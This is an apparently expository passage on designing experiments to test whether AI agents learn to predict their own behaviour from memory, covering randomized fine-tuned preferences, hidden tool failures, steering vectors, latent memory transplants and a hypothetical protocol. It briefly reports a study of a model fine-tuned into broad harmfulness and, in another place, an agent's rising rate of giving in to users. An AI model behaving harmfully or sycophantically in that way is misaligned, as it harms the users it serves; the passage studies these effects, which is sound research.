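A test of memory needs behavior that the training data does not describe and that training did not produce. Otherwise, a model could predict the behavior correctly with an empty memory. If the training data describes the behavior, the model may repeat the description. If training produced the behavior, its cause is in the model's weights, so the model might work out, when asked, what it will do. That training might also have taught the model to describe the behavior, even if no text described it.

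### Preferences that common sense can't guess

The best-known experiments use behavior that the model was trained to show but that was never described to it. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100.

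Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for floor space and −40 for ceiling height, and ignore the other three attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for floor space and 0.5 for ceiling height, while condo B scores 0.5 and 0.1. Macbeth's totals are then

A: 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 34

B: 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 26

so he picks condo A. The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 such choices for each character. The training examples showed which option the character picked but never mentioned the weights.

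Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated from these how much weight each model gave each attribute. The estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations that included none of their choices, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The fine-tuned models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. To check for guessing, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned these preferences. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense was almost no help in guessing, because most people like high ceilings but Macbeth was as likely to dislike them as to like them.

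A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Training the models to give correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers hadn't installed, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Without randomization, a model can do well on a test of introspection without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of good and bad actions and had to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal states. The model did well, but the labels largely reflected whether the action was wrong, so it could get them right by judging the action. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on a random division of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to the level of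 always giving the most common label.

### Can models describe what they have learned to do?

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models can describe broader tendencies that they learned from examples. In one experiment, which Lindsey summarizes, they fine-tuned a model to make risky decisions. They then asked it to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". The training examples contained risky choices but no statement that the model liked risk.

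Such self-descriptions can also change when the behavior changes back. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it generally more harmful, and then on data that reversed this. The harmful version rated itself as more harmful than the original and repaired versions rated themselves, without seeing any examples of its behavior. A model can therefore correctly describe its new behavior before it has any record of that behavior.

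A model may need very little training to develop behavioral self-awareness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the smallest possible kind of adapter can produce it, although the model's internal representation of the behavior is specific to one domain.

But a model can also learn a behavior well and describe it badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preferences on open models and tested them at several points during training. Before training, the larger models' reports matched their choices moderately well, probably because both followed common sense. Random preferences took away this advantage:

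| | Choices and assigned weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Plunkett and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini (Plunkett and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B after 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B after 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B already made nearly the right choices but couldn't say much about why. Over the next 2,000 steps its choices improved slightly and its reports improved enormously, although the training never included a report. (Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between the two stages.)

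The smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices. For example, a model that consistently picked quiet hotels for a character might report that it gave noise a positive weight. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

The delay may not be typical. When the same Qwen model reasoned before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout. In Gemma 4, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. But some Gemma models also chose well and described their choices badly, so the gap between behavior and self-description isn't unique to Qwen.

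A model may know about a fine-tuned behavior even if it can't describe it without a record, so that inability doesn't make the behavior suitable for a memory test. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a model that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence. Words related to this habit were active in its internal states, but it didn't mention the habit until the researchers attached an adapter they had trained to make models report such behaviors. This method isn't reliable either. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested it on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, and the rate at which it produced reports ranged from 0% to 100%.

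If such a model correctly describes its habit after reading a record, the record might only have helped it express what its weights already contained. The researchers would then credit memory with something the model had learned in training.

### Does the model look up a stored fact?

Singh and colleagues raise another objection to the results on random preferences. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" that the model looks up when asked. The report would be accurate, but the model wouldn't have examined how it makes the choice. This is more plausible because the experiment's format lets the model answer by recalling a fact about a fictional character instead of one about itself.

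Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have taught the models to report their preferences. Morris and Plunkett (2025) discuss the problem more generally in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. If training makes a model risk-seeking and separately stores the belief "I am risk-seeking", the belief will be true, but it won't depend on the model's attitude to risk. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had left open whether the behavior and the self-description were "two different effects of the same training data".

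In principle, one could test whether a model examines its preference or looks up a stored fact about it by removing the preference and changing nothing else. A model that had been looking up the fact would still report the preference. Nobody can yet remove a preference that precisely. The repaired GPT-4.1 doesn't settle the question, because the training that made it less harmful may also have replaced what it had stored about itself.

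A stored fact could also explain the result of another experiment. In *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to begin its responses with randomly chosen words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", though it had not been trained on them. The paper suggests that the model had learned to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to a question about that prompt. Self-simulation would explain the result about as well, since computing a response includes computing its first word.

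This dispute matters much more for introspection than for memory. Whether a model looks up a fact or examines a preference, it uses something that training put into its weights. The experiments with random preferences rule out guessing from common sense, but they show what a model can learn from training, not from a record.

Fine-tuning can be a form of memory if developers train a model on its own past actions and their outcomes. But Macbeth's choices came from a formula, not from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so the training examples didn't record either model's experience. Training a model on its real record would solve this, although Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes the behavior.

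### Behavior that arises after training

Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and changing something else that affects the model's behavior. The simplest approach is to give the model a tool that fails at a hidden rate.

The tool needs a neutral name, because models know a lot about familiar tools. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections, then replaced names like "read_file" with random codes. Fifteen models completed all five tasks in 93% of sessions with the original names and 32% with the random ones. This drop is a rough measure of how much the models had relied on the names.

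Toh and colleagues also made valid calls fail at random with a timeout message. This lowered the average from 32% to 26%, but Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every session. Failed calls didn't count toward the limit on the number of actions, so an agent could keep retrying. If a model completes every task regardless of the hidden failure rate, its predictions of success on whole tasks can't show whether it has learned that rate. Researchers would have to make failed calls affect whether the model completes the task, for example by allowing only one attempt, or ask the model to forecast how many calls will fail.

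An agent can also mask a tool's failures by using other tools at the same time. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of tools that did the same job and silently changed which group worked. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns because it often called several groups at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 39%. Researchers therefore have to measure what each agent does instead of assuming that it matches the rate they set.

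Tools can differ in quality as well as reliability. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) had models play chess by choosing among several programs that suggest moves. The programs looked identical but were set to play at ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. Researchers could adapt this to self-prediction by giving each copy of a model only one of the programs, always under the same name, and asking the copy how many of its next ten games it will win.

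The software around a model can also impose a handicap. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), the environment corrupted or withheld the information an agent's tools returned, but the agent otherwise worked the same way. Agents that benefited from accurate information could do worse with persistently misleading information than with none. For a test of self-prediction, the software might hide test results from one copy of a coding agent, or show it only the first 200 lines of each file it opens.

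Some handicaps come from arbitrary conventions. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues used services where the meaning of a number depended on the version. Priority 1, for example, was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other, and the documentation didn't say which applied. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, mostly because their usual assumption happened to fit. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents that had done an earlier task on the same version, where the user had explained the numbers, succeeded every time. Agents that had experience with the other version succeeded only 23% of the time.

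Xu and colleagues ran every test with both conventions. If they had used only the one where January is month 1, the agents would have looked just as competent without experience as with it.

An agent with a faulty tool is partly learning about the tool rather than itself, but its forecast of its own success can still come from its record, which is all the source claim requires. To test whether a model knows its own conduct, researchers can install a quirk, meaning an unusual habit. For instance, software could choose 30% of an agent's tasks at random and add a hidden instruction to ask the user a question before starting. The model that makes the forecast would never see this instruction. If the agent follows it reliably and rarely asks questions otherwise, it will ask a question before about 30% of its tasks, a habit that its training didn't produce.

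### Why assign quirks at random to twin copies?

Even an artificial quirk can match what a model already expects of itself. If researchers choose a success rate of 80% and the model has always expected 80%, a correct forecast is not evidence that it used its memory. Researchers can deal with this by making several twin copies and drawing a different rate for each.

Let qᵢ be the rate that the researchers assign to copy i, and fᵢ the forecast that this copy makes before it has a record. All the copies have the same weights and receive the same instructions, so

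fᵢ = m + eᵢ

where m is the expectation they all share and eᵢ is random variation in how the model answers. Since the researchers draw qᵢ without regard to either, the expected covariance between fᵢ and qᵢ is zero. In other words, the copies with high rates have no tendency to make higher forecasts. Once each copy has its own record, its forecast can depend on qᵢ through the outcomes it has seen.

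Suppose five copies of the coding agent from the earlier examples use a tool with different success rates. If each log of 20 attempts exactly matches the assigned rate, the forecasts are the same as with the twins' borrowed logs, but this time each one moves toward the copy's own true rate:

| Assigned success rate | Forecast without a record | Forecast after 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 33% |
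| 30% | 80% | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Average error | 34 points | 11 points |

The copy with the 90% rate had a forecast close to that rate before it had any experience, so testing it alone would show little of the record's benefit. The benefit is much clearer across all five copies, because their forecasts rise with the assigned rates once they have the record.

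Random assignment also lets us calculate how likely the result is to happen by chance. If the records had no effect, every way of matching the five forecasts to the five rates would be equally likely. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so the forecasts would line up perfectly with the rates less than 1% of the time. With only three copies, there are six ways, so this would happen about 17% of the time.

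Ye's experiment comes fairly close to this design. An agent works through a series of turns, and the run then splits into three branches that share this history. In each of two branches, a different group of tools starts to work, and in the third, nothing changes. A difference between the branches can't come from the model's weights or its earlier experience, since these are identical. But Ye measured which tools the agents used and didn't ask them to predict their own behavior.

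Another approach is to control the training data, so that researchers know the prior instead of making it equal across copies. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent plays text puzzles in which it might open a chest with a key or a hammer. The researchers wrote the training text themselves. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In one setting, there is a 5% chance that the rule has changed and the key no longer works. After k failures of the key, an ideal agent should believe that the rule has changed with probability

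0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Researchers could use the same approach to calculate how far a given record should move a model's forecast. With an ordinary commercial model they can't, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what its training data implies about a tool. Random assignment works without this knowledge.

### How could a model discover its quirk without the record?

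Random assignment makes the copies' expectations equal only if nothing else reveals which copy has which quirk. The instructions could reveal this. A description such as "experimental file reader" would make most readers expect failures, and a copy with that description might lower its forecast before using the tool.

Smaller differences in wording can change behavior too. When Ye described the same tools as rival services instead of parts of a single service, agents used fewer groups of tools per turn in 53 of 64 matched comparisons. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to about one. Ye therefore used neutral descriptions in the main experiment and checked for signs that the agents had recognized that they were being tested.

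Researchers can check for leaks by asking each copy for a forecast before it has any experience. If the forecasts already rise with the assigned rates, information about the quirks has leaked. Researchers can also show a separate model everything the predictor sees except the record, and ask it to guess which copy has which quirk. If nothing has leaked, its guesses should be no better than chance. The copies may still suspect that someone has sabotaged their tools, but this should lower all their forecasts about equally and not help them tell high rates from low ones.

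The model might also detect the quirk while it makes the forecast, by calling the tool a few times and counting the failures. Researchers should therefore take the tool away during the forecast.

This is harder when the quirk is inside the model. Researchers can change a model's behavior without training by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes its internal states in a certain direction. But models can sometimes detect these changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with vectors for concepts such as bread. In one setting, the model detected 10.8% of the vectors and never reported one that wasn't there. After the researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without a vector. So a model may have some information about a change even when it reports nothing.

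A model with a steering vector may detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues compared steering vectors with prompts that told a model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these prompts as interference with their internal states. In a test of self-prediction, a copy with a strong vector might likewise become less confident without identifying its quirk. If the strongest vectors also cause the most failures, its forecast would then look well informed. Researchers could give the other copies equally strong vectors that don't affect the behavior, which should make any general disturbance about equal across copies.

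It is safer to apply the quirk only while the actor works and to turn it off for the predictor. Researchers can then repeat the forecast with the quirk turned on and the memory empty:

| Memory | Quirk during the forecast | What it would mean if forecasts follow the assigned quirks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Off | The instructions or something else in the setup leaked |
| Empty | On | The model can detect the quirk on the spot |
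| Its own record | Off | The model learned from the record, if the forecasts with an empty memory show no leak |

The record can also contain the answer. If a log includes the line "simulated failure, rate 0.5", the model could copy the rate without learning anything from its attempts. The same problem arises if the question-asking agent's log includes the hidden instruction. Researchers should remove the instruction and the software's settings but keep the agent's questions and the results of its work, because the agent is supposed to learn from them.

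## How do the tests change when memory is not text?

Most of the controls so far require researchers to read the record and edit it, for example by shuffling outcomes among tasks, cutting a log down to five entries, or marking a failed job as a success. Researchers can't make these edits directly to a latent memory, which consists of numbers that the model computed and saved. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, point out that the individual numbers in such states have no straightforward meaning for a human reader. There is no separate entry for a failed job that a researcher could find and change. Researchers can still reset the whole state, copy it, or build a new one from edited sessions.

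### How does a latent memory carry information forward?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMem*, added a latent memory to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model reads a long history in chunks. It keeps the recent chunks in its context window, where it can look up exact words, and drops the oldest ones when the window is full. A second branch of the network runs alongside and maintains a state of fixed size, about 19 million numbers. With every token, the branch lets part of the old state fade, erases some of what would interfere with the new input, and writes something new. In symbols,

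M(t+1) = U(M(t), X(t+1))

where M(t) is the memory state so far, X(t+1) is the next input, and U is an update rule that the branch learned in training. The new state depends only on the old state and the new input. The model never goes back to earlier inputs, so anything that U leaves out is lost.

Liu and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained the branch on questions about text that had mostly left the window, so storing useful information would help it answer. Their software deletes the state when a request ends, so a developer would have to save and reload it to use it in another session.

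Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, designed a memory to last across sessions. It is a bank of 64 rows of numbers attached to Flan-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters. In the basic version, each message goes through the same steps:

1. The model converts the new message into vectors (lists of numbers).
2. It answers using these vectors and the bank that earlier messages left behind.
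3. A write rule multiplies everything in the bank by 0.95 and adds content from the new message.
4. The system discards the vectors and keeps the bank, even if the next message comes in a later session.

In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, Jeong (2026) tried six versions of a memory bank in GPT-2. Jeong trained only a small adapter that lets the model read the bank and left the model's own weights unchanged. Three of the versions almost completely failed until the bank was ten times larger.

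### When does the state deserve credit?

Liu and colleagues say a model truly carries memory only if it can rely on the state after the evidence has completely left the context. A test of self-knowledge should require the same. Researchers should remove the log, the notes and the old tool results from the predictor's context before it makes its forecast, because the forecast could otherwise come from that text.

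An experiment in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) shows the problem. A model read a history in which objects swapped places, and the researchers replaced its internal state with one from a different history. When the model was free to reason in writing, it reread the original history, worked out the true locations, and undid the effect of the replacement.

Even with the evidence removed, comparing two different systems doesn't isolate the effect of memory. On LongMemEval, the final version of LiveMem answered 30.2% of the questions correctly and the unmodified Qwen3-4B answered 22.4%. But LiveMem still reached 29.4% when it started from an empty state and saw only the recent text. The older history therefore accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of its 7.8-point lead, and most of the rest probably came from the extra training. The older history added 1.5 points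 on LoCoMo and 4.2 on a test with several questions about the same set of Wikipedia articles.

### Resetting the state

Resetting a latent memory and asking again is the counterpart of deleting the log. Jeong had the model answer each question once with its bank intact and once with every number in the bank set to zero. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the bank provides. If an answer scores 0.20 with the zeroed bank and 0.28 with the intact one, the bank has provided 0.08 of a possible 0.80, or 10%. The best design for the small bank scored 18% when the relevant facts came from the last 32 messages and 9% when they were at least 256 messages old.

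The 9% is hard to believe as a measure of memory. Each new message multiplies the strength of what is already in the bank by 0.95, so after 256 more messages, a message's direct contribution shrinks to about two millionths of its original strength. Later messages may have repeated some of the facts. The score also gives credit when the bank helps on a question but records a zero when it hurts, so a bank that changed answers at random would still get a positive score.

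A bank filled from someone else's conversation would have been a useful placebo here. For self-prediction, researchers could use both the state the agent had before its first session and a state built from unrelated sessions of the same length. An all-zero state is riskier because the model's training may never have included one.

### Transplanting the state

The meaning of the numbers in a memory state depends on the weights that write and read them, so a memory swap should generally be between two copies of the same model. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small game-playing agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. In one game, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. It remembers up to 32 recent steps exactly and compresses everything earlier into a summary of four vectors. The summary stopped helping when the researchers cleared it or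 blocked the agent's access to it. When they swapped in the summary from another task, the agent's behavior shifted toward that task. In the dark room, this would mean looking for the key where the other room's key had been.

Language models respond less consistently. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied seven models that combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running state much like LiveMem's. They wrote a different fact, such as a new location for a person in a story, into the memory of the last recurrent layers. Where this worked, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven models did not use this memory at all.

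A transplant can also fail because researchers moved too little of the state. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) copied part of a model's internal state after 64 observations, from the last one or four positions in the text, into a run with only 8 observations. Llama 3.1 8B didn't measurably move toward the longer record, and copying four positions erased about half of what it had learned from the 8 observations. An agent may therefore still depend on its memory even if a partial transplant has no effect on its forecast.

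Closely related models can sometimes use each other's states. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) moved the state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model into the 9-billion-parameter version. The states have the same shape in both models, but part of the transfer still needed a learned translation and a small correction. The larger model then got 92% of the benefit it would have had from reading the 4,096 tokens of text directly.

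Villani also gave the larger model states from the wrong documents. Its average error in predicting the next token was 1.99 with the right state, 2.84 with an empty one and 3.18 with a wrong one. False information in the wrong state therefore accounts for 0.34 of the 1.19 gap between the right and wrong states. Shuffled records cause the same kind of damage, so experiments on self-prediction should also include an empty state.

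If two twins differ only in their state, a complete transplant makes them identical, so their forecasts must match apart from chance. The forecast may still not follow the donor's success rate. The transplant is more informative when an agent also keeps written notes, because researchers can then give it a twin's state, leave its own notes in place, and see whether its forecast follows the state or the notes.

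The reader swap becomes harder to interpret. An outsider with different weights usually can't read the state, so the agent will seem to have privileged access only because of the state's format. A fairer test would give the outsider the recorded sessions as text. Researchers could also train a probe, a simple program that looks for a particular piece of information in the state. Wang and colleagues used probes to recover hidden facts about the task from their agent's summaries. If a probe trained on the states of other twins predicts an agent's success rate as well as the agent does, the state offers no advantage that only the agent can use.

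### Replaying the sessions

Researchers can recover most of the controls used with text memory by saving the sessions and running them through a fresh copy of the model. If the copy starts from the same state and processes the same inputs with the same update rule, it should end up with the same memory. The saved sessions have to contain everything the original processed, including any hidden reasoning.

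Villani found that restoring a saved state in the same model gave identical outputs, but processing a text in eight pieces instead of one pass gave slightly different results. Researchers should therefore keep the original divisions and replay the unedited sessions at least twice to see how much the forecasts vary when nothing has changed.

Wang and colleagues already use replay in training. Each update changes the agent's weights, so the old summaries no longer fit, and the system rebuilds them from the recorded steps. To test self-knowledge, researchers would edit the sessions before replaying them. For the coding agent that attempted 80 bug fixes and succeeded at 48, they could shuffle the outcomes among the jobs and remove error messages that give away the original results. The new state would differ from the original mainly in which jobs had failed.

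Researchers could also replay a different model's sessions to the fresh copy, which avoids the problem of incompatible states. The copy would read about these jobs instead of doing them, but an update rule like LiveMem's processes words the same way whether the copy wrote them or a researcher supplied them.

Replay makes it easy to vary the amount of experience, though a state of fixed size may stop gaining from it. Take the earlier agent with a prior of 80%, worth ten attempts, and a true success rate of 50%. Suppose its memory of each job fades by 5% with every new job. The weights of all past jobs then add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however many there were, and the forecast can't fall below (8 + 10)/(10 + 20) = 60%:

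| Attempts | Forecast from a complete log | Forecast from a fading memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 60% | 63% |
| 80 | 53% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 60% |

A fading memory gives a more accurate estimate than a full count after behavior changes. The earlier model's rate of giving in to users rose from 20% to 60%. After 80 new episodes, a memory with this rate of fading gives an estimate of about 59%, while the full count gives 40%.

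### Does a latent state hold more than a summary?

A latent state can't contain more information about the past than the sessions it came from. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument about written summaries, and it applies equally to memory stored as numbers. But a latent state may preserve something that a summary leaves out, such as signs of uncertainty that the model computed during a job and never put into words.

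The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared LiveMem with a version of the same model that kept rewriting a text memory of up to 8,000 tokens. The text memory did better on LongMemEval (38.6% to 30.2%) and worse on LoCoMo (17.5% to 31.4%). In *Memorilla* (2026), an agent with a latent memory of its own turns completed 37.5% of text-based games in at least one of three attempts, while the same agent with its full history in context completed 25.0%. The full history contains at least as much information, so the latent memory must have made that information easier to use.

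Researchers could compare these forms of memory on self-knowledge by giving one twin the state, another a summary of the same sessions, and a third the full text, then having each forecast its success on different kinds of job. A partial correlation would show whether the forecasts from the state help predict success once those from the summary are taken into account. If the twin with the state forecasts better than even the twin with the full text, the state has made the experience more usable, as in *Memorilla*, rather than added to it.

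Researchers have tried all of these controls in some form, but to study recall or task performance rather than self-prediction:

| Control | What researchers have tried | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Liu and colleagues and Jeong, on questions about the past | Forecasts before and after a reset |
| Transplant | Wang and colleagues, between game tasks | Twins with different success rates |
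| Replay | Wang and colleagues, to rebuild states in training | Replaying sessions with edited outcomes |
| Latent state or text | Liu and colleagues, on answering questions | Forecasts from the same sessions |

### What if the memory is in the weights?

Developers can also train an agent on its past, which stores the memory in its weights. According to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), this kind of memory has no hard capacity limit, but each addition requires a training step, whereas a latent state updates as the model reads.

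In *Memoirs of a Learning Machine*, Drake (2026) proposes making this a regular part of an agent's development. In Autobiographical Self-Training, an agent would train on dated records of its own observations, actions, internal states and outcomes, along with its memories and its earlier models of itself. Drake predicts that this may measurably improve the agent's model of itself, and proposes baselines and ablations for five abilities: self-prediction, attributing agency, continuity over time, recovery from disturbances, and a coherent identity. The proposal is untested, and Drake doesn't claim that such training would make an agent conscious.

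The most useful ablation for the source claim would be to train one copy on its own record, a second on a twin's record, and a third on its own record with the outcomes shuffled. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a neural network that recorded what happened when it altered parts of itself. A self-model fitted to these records predicted the effects of new alterations with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.11 for one fitted to records in which the effects were shuffled among the alterations. However, adding up the recorded effects of single alterations worked almost as well as the self-model for choosing what to alter.

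Training on a record also changes the agent's behavior, as Blandfort and Pawar found, so every copy should forecast the same actor.

Once experience is in the weights, you can't tell from the final weights alone which part came from the original training. Separating the training prior from experience then requires a cutoff date and a copy of the weights saved on that date. Say developers save a coding agent on 1 March, let it work until June, and then train it on its jobs. The March copy forecasts 80% success in Rust and the June copy 46%. The 34-point drop must come from something after 1 March, but not necessarily from the jobs. If the developers also added new public text in June, the agent may have read about the weaknesses of models like itself. Training a third copy on everything except the job records would settle whether the drop came from the jobs.

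The choice of date also affects what counts as experience. Before release, companies often train a model on its own graded answers. What the model learned from those grades counts as experience if the date falls before that training, and as part of the prior if it falls after. Researchers should therefore state the date, and they should keep the copy because they can't test the claim without it.

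### Can researchers look inside?

In their experiment with random preferences, Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between models that report their preferences accurately and models that don't. Such a difference could help distinguish a report that draws on the preference itself from one that repeats a separately stored fact. They started from the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B, which both chose well but differed in how well they reported. They then trained small adapters for 32 new characters on top of each version, using the same data for both.

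They then gradually turned each adapter on and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the model's output, once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. The overlap between the two sets of contributions is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if the sets are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models, whose reports matched their choices, and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, contributions to both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

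A more direct test supported this. The researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share of the effect. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much better when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

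The overlap doesn't show whether an individual model is faithful, because the two groups' scores partly coincide. A faithful model with a low score might also be reporting a separately stored fact. All the faithful models are built on one version of Qwen and all the unfaithful ones on another, so some other difference between the versions could have affected the scores.

A similar measurement on a memory state could show which parts of an agent's stored experience its forecast depends on. Researchers could replay the same sessions twice, once with the true outcomes and once with successes and failures swapped, then move parts of one resulting state into the other. Any part that changes the forecast must carry information about the outcomes, since little else differs. If the same parts also change how the agent behaves, its forecast and behavior probably draw on the same stored information.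 This test would be most useful for habits the agent picked up from experience. When a tool fails at random, the cause lies outside the state, so a forecast can come entirely from experience even if it shares no stored information with the agent's behavior.

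## What would a complete experiment look like?

A complete experiment would give many copies of one agent different weaknesses at random, let each copy work until it has a record, and then vary the record to see whether the copy's forecasts depend on it. No study seems to have run the full set of controls on an agent with persistent memory.

Blandfort and Pawar come closest to a complete experiment. They fixed their claims in advance, had models read each other's histories, and checked whether training on a record changed the behavior. But they compiled the histories themselves as lists of measured rates, so no agent built up a memory over several sessions.

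In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied agents that built up memories, but measured their behavior and not their self-predictions. Fifty agents chatted on three simulated social platforms, and the researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. At eleven points in each run, they copied every agent's complete state and tested the copies separately, so the tests couldn't influence the originals. When they swapped memories within 20 pairs of agents, the recipients' behavior moved about 60% of the way toward the donors'.

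The following design combines these methods with the controls from earlier sections. It is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

### The protocol

The agent fixes bugs and keeps a text log of its jobs. The twelve kinds of job are small, medium and large changes in each of four programming languages. The agent edits files with a neutrally named tool, and the researchers' software makes this tool silently lose some edits. The agent gets one attempt at each job, so a lost edit usually means failure.

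1. The researchers save the agent before it has any experience and start 42 copies from the saved version.
2. For each copy, they draw at random how often the tool loses edits in each language and for each size of change.
3. Each copy forecasts its success rate for all twelve kinds of job.
4. Each copy does 120 jobs, 20 of each of six kinds, in its own random order. Hidden tests decide whether a job succeeded, and the result goes into the log.
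5. The researchers freeze the logs.
6. A fresh run of the agent reads a frozen log and, without access to the tool, forecasts the success rate for the six kinds of job that the copy hasn't done yet.
7. Other fresh runs, with the copy's faulty tool, do 25 jobs of each of these six kinds with the log in memory and 25 without it.
8. The researchers draw new failure rates, ask for forecasts again immediately, let the copies do another 120 jobs, and repeat steps 5 to 7.

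A copy can forecast its success rate on a kind of job it has never done because its failures follow a pattern. Say it succeeded at 80% of small changes in Python, 60% of large changes in Python, and 50% of small changes in Rust. Its success rate in Python was 20 points lower for large changes, so it should expect about 30% for large changes in Rust. A twin with rates of 40%, 60% and 70% on the same three kinds of job should expect about 90%. A model that only knows that Rust and large changes are hard for AI systems would forecast the first copy's rate well, but its forecast for the twin would be far too low.

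Some copies may by chance draw nearly the same failure rate for everything, which leaves them with no pattern to learn. When Atkinson and colleagues drew random preferences for fictional characters, they avoided this problem by rescaling each character's preferences so that the strongest one always had the maximum strength. Rescaling the failure rates could work here too, as long as the researchers do it before they see any forecasts.

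The forecasts in step 3 show whether anything has leaked, but the researchers could also check the setup directly. *When Does Memory Help?* used a program to confirm that the facts an agent needed to remember appeared nowhere else in the task. Without memory, its agents solved none of the tasks that depended on those facts.

### What should go into the log?

The copies should do the 120 jobs themselves, because agents don't treat an invented history the same way as their own. Xu and colleagues changed a service without telling the agents. Out-of-date experience lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points when the agents had done the earlier task themselves, but by only 11 points when the researchers had written the history and included a step for checking the result.

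The log should also contain plain results instead of lessons, at least in the main experiment. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave eleven models a choice between two tools, along with a log of hundreds of runs in which one tool was clearly more reliable. In some cases, the better tool had just failed by chance and the model had written a lesson about it. With that lesson in memory, fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake, but Qwen 3.8 Max made it 39.1% of the time. An agent that writes such lessons could therefore forecast poorly even when its log is good.

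Early luck can have lasting effects on an agent with memory. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times under identical conditions. Adding a memory system increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. One memory system raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the order was random. A result from one copy of an agent and one task order could therefore be due to chance or to the order.

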